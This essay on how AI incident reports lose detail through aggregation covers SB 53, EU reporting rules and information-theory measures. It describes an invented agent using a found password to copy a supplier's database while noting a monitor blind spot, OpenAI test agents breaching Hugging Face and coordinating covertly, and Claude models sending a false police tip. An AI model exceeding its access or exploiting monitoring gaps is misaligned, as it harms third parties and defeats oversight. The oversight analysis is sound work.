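# Information loss when AI risk reports pass through layers of aggregation

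## How a risk report travels and how detail drops out

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, keep detailed records of what goes wrong with their systems and what those systems can do under test. Few people outside the companies read these records. Regulators, legislators and the public read reports based on them, and several groups have usually changed a report before it reaches these readers. A safety team has shortened it, a lawyer has removed passages, an industry body has removed the company's name, and an agency has combined it with other reports. Most of these changes are made for good reasons, but most also leave the final reader unable to answer some question that the original would have settled.

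The raw record is the original logs, test results and staff accounts. A layer is anyone who receives a report, changes it and passes it on. An intermediary is a layer that belongs to neither the company nor the regulator, such as an industry body or an outside evaluator. Oversight fidelity is how well the final reader can answer the questions they could have answered from the raw record.

Two kinds of report travel this way. An incident report describes something that happened. A capability report describes what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or break into a network, whether or not anyone has used it for that.

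### One incident, from the log to the annual report

In an invented case, an AI agent, a language model that carries out long tasks with software tools, is working through failing tests at a frontier developer at 2:14 one morning. It finds a password in a configuration file, logs in to a supplier's server and copies a customer database that it had no permission to access. A monitor raises an alert 41 minutes later, when the copy reaches the developer's own machines, and the engineer on call shuts the agent down. The data goes no further. The engineer's log records the commands, the owner of the password, and a line from the agent's written reasoning stating that the monitor does not cover the supplier's network. The engineer also notes in the log that two similar alerts came in the month before and that colleagues closed both as false alarms.

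A full raw record would hold much more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to identify what investigators need after a security incident involving an agent. The list includes the agent's messages and reasoning text, the data it read and wrote, the tools it could have used and those it did use, and the chain of delegation back to whoever set the task. Much of this is unreadable until someone interprets it. For example, an investigator may have to work out that a logged click on a region of a web page was a click on the "approve" button. Logs can also be deleted too early. EU law requires that they be kept for at least six months, but an attacker who compromises a system gradually may take longer than that. Staff accounts matter too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of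 generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The company's safety team then condenses the sixty pages of log into two, which say that the agent used credentials outside its assigned scope, that staff contained the event, and that the cause was a password in plain text. This summary is accurate, but it leaves out the monitor's blind spot, which the team took for one odd remark among many, and the two earlier alerts, which have their own ticket numbers. Summaries also tend to omit how sure people were. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Without a mark like this, readers two layers up can't tell an engineer's guess at the cause from a confirmed cause.

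The lawyers then ask whether the event meets the reporting threshold, the legal or agreed test for whether the company has to report it. Filtering by threshold is the bluntest of the operations because it removes whole events. Sidhu and colleagues found that many definitions count only harm that has already occurred, which leaves out near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose the lawyers decide that this event was a near miss and that the company will report it voluntarily to its industry body. The two earlier alerts never get that far. Some filter of this kind is unavoidable because an agency could not read every alert, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but necessary. But someone who reads only the final reports cannot tell whether there were few incidents that year or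 the threshold was high. Thresholds also consistently exclude harms that look trivial individually but serious in total.

The lawyers also redact the report, removing chosen passages or figures before it goes forward. They take out the supplier's name, the make of the monitor and the sentence about the plain-text password, which a plaintiff could quote. Readers can tell that something is missing if the lawyers black the words out, but not if they rewrite the paragraph around the gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which calls for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, proposes that the evaluator state whether any redaction is material to a report's conclusions. The evaluator could do this without revealing what was removed.

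At the industry body, a clerk de-identifies the report by removing the details that show who sent it or which company it concerns, and changes the date to a quarter of the year. The regulator can then no longer ring the engineer or tell whether two reports came from the same company. The clerk also picks a category from a list, in this case "unauthorised access, contained". Categories make reports comparable, but they discard whatever the list has no heading for. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme built around AI techniques that predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories coarse enough for a fair number of reports to fall into each, because a rare combination of categories can identify a company about as well as its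 name would. This conflicts with the regulator's needs, because a rare combination may be what it most needs to hear about.

The regulator receives four such entries in a year and adds them up. Combining reports into totals, averages or a single summary is called aggregation. The form that loses the most detail is netting, in which an agency offsets increases against decreases, so that three new incidents and three closed ones become "no change in open cases". Aggregation is also useful, because someone has to hold reports from several companies before anyone can see a pattern across them, but the law seldom requires this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 survey, found no reporting duty that requires anyone to aggregate reports across providers or compare them across models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no duty to report serious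 incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

The last loss of detail comes from delay. The agency's annual report comes out fourteen months after the incident, and its only sentence on the matter is that developers reported four incidents of unauthorised access, all contained. By then the company has replaced the model and deleted the logs. Nobody in the chain wrote anything false, but a legislator who reads the sentence cannot find out that a monitor had a blind spot or that staff had dismissed two warnings.

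### What capability reports lose

Capability reports mostly lose detail about the test method. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 3 of 40 attempts, and the testers suspect that better prompting would double the rate. If the company publishes only that the model "did not reach the threshold", readers cannot tell how close it came or how rigorous the test was. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what companies might disclose about their internal tests into three levels. The lowest consists of assertions about the test runs. The middle level adds a description of the method, with sample sizes and confidence intervals. The highest adds full reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a technical annex with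 the prompts, the scoring criteria and the scaffolding (software that testers wrap around a model to help it act), all of which another laboratory would need to repeat the test.

Outside reviews of a company's models and safeguards can lose detail in the same way. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They favour publishing a detailed report at least quarterly. With only a bare statement, the public doesn't learn what the reviewers found.

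A missing capability report is also harder to interpret than a missing incident report, for which the hopeful explanation is that nothing happened. When no capability report arrives, the model may be harmless, nobody may have tested it, or the company may have tested it and kept the result. Companies' promises to share such results leave them discretion. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says the company will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, subject to confidentiality. The reviewers called this wording fairly vague and gave it half marks. Some in-house uses of models may also go unreported if companies report only when they release a model, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns.

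### What a later layer cannot restore

Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, puts a limit on what any later layer can do about this. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of doubt. If a fact X can take several values with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

in units called bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the amount by which reading Y reduces doubt about X.

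Let X be the raw record, Y the company's report, and Z a summary that the regulator writes from Y alone. Then X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, and the data processing inequality holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The regulator's summary can hold no more information about the raw record than the company's report did. A layer that works only from what it received cannot restore information that an earlier layer removed, even with skilled analysts or a better statistical model.

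The condition "from Y alone" matters because the limit no longer applies once the regulator has another source of information about X, such as an inspector who reads the logs or an employee who telephones the agency. The condition also helps explain an apparent contradiction. *Hierarchical reporting aggregation and information cascades* (2006) argues that aggregation can improve what reaches the top of an organisation. When lower tiers send up only an overall recommendation, the people above them are less certain, and so more willing to use their own judgement instead of rubber-stamping it. The improvement comes from knowledge the upper tiers already had, so a regulator with no independent information about a company would not benefit in this way.

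The inequality gives a direction and no amount. Accountants tried to supply the amount in the 1960s, because company accounts are a chain of the same sort: thousands of transactions go into accounts, accounts into headings, headings into totals. Liang (2026), in *Three Entropy Measures of Double-Entry Bookkeeping Graph Classification Structure*, credits the economist Henri Theil and the accounting scholar Baruch Lev with bringing Shannon's entropy to financial statements. Theil's *On the use of Information Theory Concepts*, from 1969, treats each item as a fraction of its total and measures how the fractions change. Lev (1968), in *The aggregation problem in financial statements*, took up the merging of items. On this approach, as the reading notes *Accounting and Information Theory* (2022) set it out, merging a pair of items S lowers the entropy of the statement from H to H′, and the loss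 is

H − H′ = P_S · H_S

where P_S is the pair's share of the total and H_S is the entropy of the split between the two. Theil's general formula, which *Similarity Measures, Author Cocitation Analysis, and Information Theory* (2009) restates, divides the entropy of any grouped data into a part between the groups and a weighted part within them. A report that gives only group totals loses the second part.

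Suppose a report covers sixteen incidents: eight data leaks, four stolen accounts, two harmful answers and two agents that broke out of their test environment. The entropy is 1.75 bits. Merging the last two kinds as "other" loses 0.25 bits, while merging the two largest kinds would lose 0.69. Anyone who follows the measure therefore merges the smallest categories first, which here hides the escapes under "other". According to the notes, the method considers only an item's relative size, not its importance. That may be acceptable for a balance sheet, but it is a serious defect for catastrophic risk, where the rare event is the one that matters.

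Measurements on real data are scarce. *Information theoretic approach for accounting classification* (Ribeiro and Prataviera, 2014) traces 2,075 transactions from two years of a small Brazilian company's books up a five-level chart of accounts. In the first year, the information about the kind of transaction fell from 4.005 bits at the finest level to 2.178 at the top. In the second year, when the company did a wider variety of business, it fell from 5.519 to 2.453. About half of each year's loss came at the first step up from the individual entries. One small firm proves little about AI companies, but if their reporting chains behave at all similarly, much of the detail is lost at the first layer, inside the company, where no outsider observes it.

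### Enough for one question

Nobody needs the whole raw record, X, and a regulator usually has a particular question, Q. A summary T is sufficient for Q if it keeps everything in X that is relevant to Q, that is, if I(Q;T) = I(Q;X). Someone with T can then answer Q as well as someone with every log. Sufficiency does not depend much on length, so a single number can be sufficient when a long report is not.

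Go back to the four incidents in the annual report, and suppose that there are four developers and that each incident was equally likely to fall on any of them. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely assignments. The regulator wants to know whether one developer had three or more, which would point to trouble at one company and not across the industry. All four incidents fall on a single developer in 4 of the assignments. Exactly three do in 48: four choices of developer, four choices of which incident went elsewhere, three choices of where it went. The answer is therefore yes in 52 cases of 256, or 20%, and the doubt that remains is

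−0.203 log₂ 0.203 − 0.797 log₂ 0.797 = 0.73 bits

The total has not helped at all, because all 256 assignments have the same total.

| What the regulator reads | Assignments still possible | Chance that one developer had three or more | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four incidents | 256 | 20% | 0.73 bits |
| Four incidents, at two developers | 84 | 57% | 0.99 bits |
| Four incidents; the most at any one developer was three | 48 | 100% | none |

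The middle row shows why a report shouldn't include detail for its own sake. Knowing the number of developers affected, a true and relevant fact, would reduce the regulator's uncertainty on average, but when the number is two, the regulator faces nearly even odds and is less certain than before. The last row answers the question without identifying anyone, since to an outsider each of the four developers is still equally likely to be the one with three. The complete assignment contains 8 bits of information, and an agency that published the maximum every year would reveal 1.22 of them on average.

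Publishing only totals does not fully hide where reports came from. Each developer knows its own count, so the other three can each narrow the developer responsible down to one of three rivals. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a more serious attack, in which a competitor files specially crafted reports and combines them with the published totals to work out what happened at another company. Adding calibrated random noise to the totals, known as differential privacy, makes that harder. The random assignment is also a simplification. Real developers differ in size and in how hard they look for problems, and the one with three reports may just have the best monitors.

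The larger limitation is that a summary is sufficient only for the questions its writer had in mind. "The most at any one developer was three" doesn't help someone who later asks whether the four incidents had a common cause. People who discard detail at each layer are guessing what others will want to know, and AI changes so fast that this is risky unless somebody keeps the raw record.

### Why layers withhold detail

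The first reason is candour, the willingness of people and companies to report fully, including their own mistakes. The engineer in the invented case wrote down that colleagues had closed two alerts, and might well have left that out if the page were going to a regulator with names attached. Charnock and colleagues expect that some staff would censor themselves with outside evaluators in the building, or move awkward conversations to channels the evaluators cannot see. European aviation law, which Pustozerova and colleagues present as a model, combines a duty to report with compulsory de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. Candour is probably the strongest argument for a chain that loses detail. Information that nobody writes down cannot reach the last reader, so a regulator may learn more from a full record without names than from a sparse one that includes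 them.

Security is the most obvious reason to leave out detail. A transcript in which a model gives working advice on a weapon also gives that advice to anyone who reads it, and a paragraph on a monitor's blind spot helps attackers evade the monitor. This reason is often temporary. Once the company has fixed the blind spot, the case for hiding it is much weaker, though the weapon advice stays dangerous.

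Trade secrets are a constant concern because the evidence an investigator wants (prompts, training environments, the design of safeguards) overlaps with what a rival would pay for. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might provoke an incident at a company with a duty to report just to expose its secrets. They also warn that fear of exposure leads to under-reporting, and cite the weak verification of the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. They propose separating the evidence a company must log from the information it must disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* likewise proposes high-level summaries for the public and fuller confidential reports for regulators and trusted third parties.

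Competition law affects industry bodies most. It restricts rivals from exchanging commercially sensitive information that could help them coordinate, such as launch dates or pricing plans, so a cautious industry body will remove such details before circulating a report among its members. There is much less reason to withhold them from a regulator.

Companies may also leave out detail to limit their legal liability. Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes, incident reports and unredacted documents may become open to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them. This gives the company a reason to share less and its lawyers a reason to have staff write less down. Avoiding liability can easily turn into avoiding embarrassment, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists public relations among the risks of disclosure, alongside security and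 intellectual property. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company removed a passage to protect its security or its reputation. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leave editorial control with the evaluator, so that a company cannot cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

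## State and EU law: what developers must report and what is passed on

California has written most of these operations into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The Act requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, and limits what OES tells anyone else. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which is specific enough to let readers follow a report from the company to the Legislature.

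### From the company to the Office of Emergency Services

A company must report a "critical safety incident", which the Act defines as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
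- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

By "catastrophic risk" the Act means a material risk, which someone could foresee, that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

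These definitions exclude many incidents. If a thief copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to tell OES. Only the deception clause covers events that have harmed no one, and it applies only when several conditions are met at once. In the invented case of the agent that copied a supplier's database and noted in its reasoning that the monitor did not cover the supplier's network, the developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that noticing a blind spot is not deception, and that one copied database is weak evidence about the risk of mass death. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the same conditions against a real case, the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026, and found it unclear whether the clause applied. They object that a company has to settle hard questions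 about deception and risk before it knows whether to file, even though filing is meant to help answer those questions.

The company applies the test itself, so OES doesn't see the borderline cases or the lawyers' reasons for excluding them. When an incident qualifies, the company must tell OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority can be a police force or another public safety agency. OES may therefore hear about the most urgent cases later than another agency does.

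The report can be very short. The Act lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The list does not include the cause, any earlier warnings, or the logs. A company that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, which is a weakness because investigators may well not know the cause after 15 days. The incident provisions also don't require the company to preserve its logs, and the Act's five-year retention rule covers only passages a company has redacted from documents it publishes.

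Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which the Act calls large frontier developers, also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to OES. The summary may leave out the details of test method that capability reports most often lose. The duty to summarize "any" assessment also does not itself require a company to make one. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum content, a company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. California partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish and comply with a framework describing how they assess internal-use risk.

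When a large developer releases a new frontier model, the public gets separate summaries of the risk assessments. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what these disclosures contain. Companies may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least know that something has been removed.

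### From OES to the Legislature and the public

OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. A legislator could therefore see a full incident report, but only if an official decides to share it. The clause permitting this does not mention the internal-use summaries, and the Act requires OES to limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature may therefore never see what companies have concluded about their most capable unreleased models.

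Journalists and researchers cannot obtain incident reports, internal-use summaries or employees' reports by request, because the Act exempts these documents from the California Public Records Act, under which people can normally ask to see state documents.

From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. OES must review what developers file but can choose whether to review what the public submits, so the annual report may omit a public tip without any sign that OES received it. OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Unlike a company that redacts a published document, OES does not have to describe what it has omitted.

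OES may also designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's. Companies may then comply with the federal rule instead, even if that rule does not require them to notify California. If OES ever uses this power, companies may report some incidents only to the federal government, and the state's annual report could omit them without being inaccurate.

### Too few companies to hide among

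De-identification protects a company when readers can't tell which of several companies a report is about, and SB 53 has covered very few. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. If OES had reported a single anonymous incident at that point, an outsider would have had a 50% chance of guessing the company, and the company that had no incident would have known it was the other one.

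Other developers have probably joined since, but the group is still small. Suppose there are five, and each is equally likely to have had the one incident in the report. An outsider then has log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of uncertainty about which company it was, and each of the four uninvolved companies has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A yes-or-no detail that divides the candidates evenly removes one bit. The quarter of the incident, the type of harm and the answer to the form's question about internal use could together easily identify the company.

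The high reporting threshold makes this worse. An AI incident that kills somebody will often have been in the news already, so removing the company's name hides little, and the annual report would mostly repeat what readers know. OES might hold new information from reports made under the deception clause, but the public has no other account of those events, so any informative detail would harm the company's interests.

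OES can protect the company by removing more detail, leaving a line such as "one critical safety incident reviewed". That hides the company fairly well but gives a legislator almost nothing to act on, because it omits the kind of failure, whether it had happened before, and whether anyone fixed it. The Attorney General has a harder version of this problem in a parallel annual report on disclosures by employees. The people who could be identified there are members of a company's safety staff, and a careless detail could end someone's career.

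### The compute line

These rules apply only to frontier models, which the Act defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by a computer). On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained below this threshold.

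Whether this puts those models outside the law depends on which computing counts toward the legal total. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Reinforcement learning now takes a good deal of computing, so a figure for the original run alone would understate the total. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has clarified that the company's figure includes the later stages. If so, it covers roughly the same computing as the legal total. The statute is unclear on whether a developer must also count the computing that a larger model uses to write training data for a smaller one.

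Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough, and a reply to backslashN points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to exceed it. But a developer must report only incidents that involve its frontier models; the Act encourages reporting for its other models but doesn't require it. An incident could meet every harm test in the statute and still not have to be reported because the Claude model involved was below the threshold.

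Outsiders could not have worked this out, because laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on such estimates when it reported that only a few models exceeded the threshold, though it correctly warned that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models below it. So whether a company owed OES a report can depend on a number that only the company has. The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and to take into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

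Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported McCandlish as saying that the company has recommended 10²⁵ operations since June, and that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. A lower threshold would reduce the small-numbers problem, since more companies would be covered and each would be harder to identify. But it might also cover smaller firms that the Legislature said it wanted to spare.

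IT之家 also reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. Arnold and Llerena instead attribute the problem to the definition of an incident. OES said the breach "did not meet the threshold", which could refer to either the compute threshold or the definition of an incident.

### The European chain

The EU's AI Act already uses the lower figure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must track serious incidents. It must report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities as appropriate.

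The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it includes the death of one person or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It still excludes near misses.

The reporting deadlines in days come from the Code of Practice rather than Article 55. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's reporting terms, which call for far more information than the Californian form.

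| | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 15 days; within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Contents | Date, reasons for reporting, short statement, whether internal use was involved | Timeline, harm, those affected, chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective action, root cause |
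| Follow-up | Optional amendment | Update every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Passed on to the public | Anonymised annual report, from 2027 | No regular incident report |

The Code gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers are unlikely to find a root cause in two days, so the AI Office needs the four-weekly updates to see how the explanation changes during the investigation. OES may receive only the company's first guess.

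Under the Code, a signatory also sends the AI Office a model report before releasing a model. The report covers the evaluations, the risks they revealed, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for going ahead. The public gets at most a summary, which the company has to publish only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. A reader of the summary may therefore be unable to tell how close the model came to a dangerous threshold, even though the AI Office has the evidence.

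Article 78 keeps the fuller version inside government by obliging the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. The European chain therefore carries more detail to the regulator but loses most of it at the last step, before it reaches the public. For example, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but the notification did not become a public account. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena would like the United States to use this provision. It would be odd for American officials to get information about American companies from Brussels, but better than not getting it.

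### New York, Illinois and a federal bill

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. All three laws therefore leave out the same events, including those too small to meet the definition. New York sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A faster report reaches the regulator while the problem is ongoing, but the people writing it will know less about what happened.

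Combining reports across states, which identical definitions would normally make easier, would add reports but few companies that they could be about, because the states largely oversee the same ones. It could also count an incident more than once. If one incident led to a filing in each of the three states and all three published anonymous counts, a reader could not tell whether there had been one incident or three.

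Arnold and Llerena also criticise the limits some state laws place on sharing assessments of internal AI use. Such information might never get beyond a state agency in Illinois, to use their example. These assessments are among the most likely sources of evidence relevant to national security, and the federal government has more of the expertise to judge that evidence.

Congress may replace all three state laws. A July 2026 LessWrong post, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would override them on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The post points out that the draft did not tie this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the state laws could stay overridden with nothing in their place.

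### How much should the law ask for?

Supporters of SB 53 see its narrowness as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies room to experiment and let the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. A narrow duty also suits an agency with many other jobs. An OES spokesperson told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some people would rather leave near misses to voluntary channels, where companies have less to fear from admitting them.

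The case for confidential filing is stronger, because it protects both candour and security. Even Arnold and Llerena, who want far more reporting, want clear confidentiality rules. They would let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that those that look hard for problems don't suffer for finding them. They also point out that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

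Confidentiality is worth granting because it encourages companies to report more detail, but California grants it without requiring much detail. The four items on its form would rarely contain a trade secret. The EU's approach makes more sense here because companies tell the AI Office a lot, and the office keeps most of it private. Arnold and Llerena argue that a light reporting duty can reasonably cover many kinds of event, since each report takes little work, and that a narrow list suits heavier demands. California combines a light duty with a narrow list.

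GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, faults the American states and the EU together. The public had learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose agents had misbehaved and the companies they had broken into. Kara took this as a sign of serious gaps, given that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief recommends that governments:

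- make near misses reportable;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigation of the most serious cases;
- require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

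Most of these proposals would improve the record before it leaves the company or have an outsider examine it. That is probably the right place to start, since later layers cannot restore lost detail. The data preservation proposal looks cheap, and it looks urgent because logs can disappear quickly. The brief's last recommendation would give some help to rival developers, who have no assurance under current EU rules of learning what went wrong at OpenAI. GovAI's list would help legislators less, because they would still depend on whatever an agency chose to release.

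*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is more sympathetic to the Californian design. It describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence when nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. The state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose how they do it, and public bodies then check their claims. The report calls the Act a critical first step, but concludes that California must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen the organisations able to test companies' claims. It also treats the sorting of incident reports as a design choice that will shape the state's approach for years. One contributor to the report now works at OES, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

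Verification is the weak part so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. LawAI adds that OES lacks clear powers to compel a company to change its behaviour. OES is also poorly placed to verify what companies report, because it knows only what they chose to write and cannot demand the logs.

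Whistleblowers are the main exception, since they give the state information that has not passed through the company's lawyers. LawAI explains that the Act protects any employee who reports a breach of it to the authorities, including a failure to report an incident. Employees who report dangers that break no law are protected only if their work involves critical safety incidents. Contractors, whom companies often use to test models, have no protection. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is no deterrent to a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee can also sue for damages.

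### California's proposed changes

On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would change much of this. They would expand safety incident reporting and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline safety standards and could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

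Outside testers could matter more than a wider reporting duty, because they would give the state evidence independent of the company's own account. How much they add will depend on whether they can see logs and interview staff, and on what they are allowed to tell the state. More reports to OES would help its staff, but they would not help the Legislature much unless lawmakers also revise the rules on the annual report. A larger number of incidents would still make it easier to publish useful categories without exposing a company.

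OES has given little sign yet of what it will publish. In August 2026 it was inviting confidential submissions on its reporting portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the page did not show how many it had received. Mission Local reported that at a hearing that month Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first annual report may not settle her question, because a report of no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies judged their incidents too minor, that the models involved fell below the compute threshold, or that a company broke the law by not reporting an incident.

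## The 2026 AI agent incidents: who was told what

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken actions on real websites that nobody had asked for, including sending police a false tip about a murder. Both companies published more than California's reporting law required, so outsiders can trace much of what each reader learned and when.

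### How the breach became public

The victim, Hugging Face, made the first public report on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. It had not yet connected the intrusion with its own tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

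Each company's logs covered only part of the incident. The technical report that OpenAI published in August explains how the two companies made the connection. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside its research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the address of an OpenAI server.

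OpenAI announced the attack publicly on 21 July, two days after the alert. The alert had come eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, so most of the delay was in noticing the attack.

The announcement gave few details, and OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary. OpenAI said it was publishing early to help defenders understand what had happened and to show what models could now do. It promised a fuller account after a review with outside advisers. It also said, accurately, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not give the date, so readers could not tell that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's own notice.

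A week later OpenAI added that the "pre-release model" in its first account was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack. Fortune (2026) noted that this update had seven bullet points, while the report Hugging Face published alongside it had 23 pages. Neither the announcement nor the July updates mentioned that the agents had worked together through an improvised message board. OpenAI first disclosed this at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

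The 37-page technical report followed on 26 August. It showed that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs three times before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, the most important facts for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the breach.

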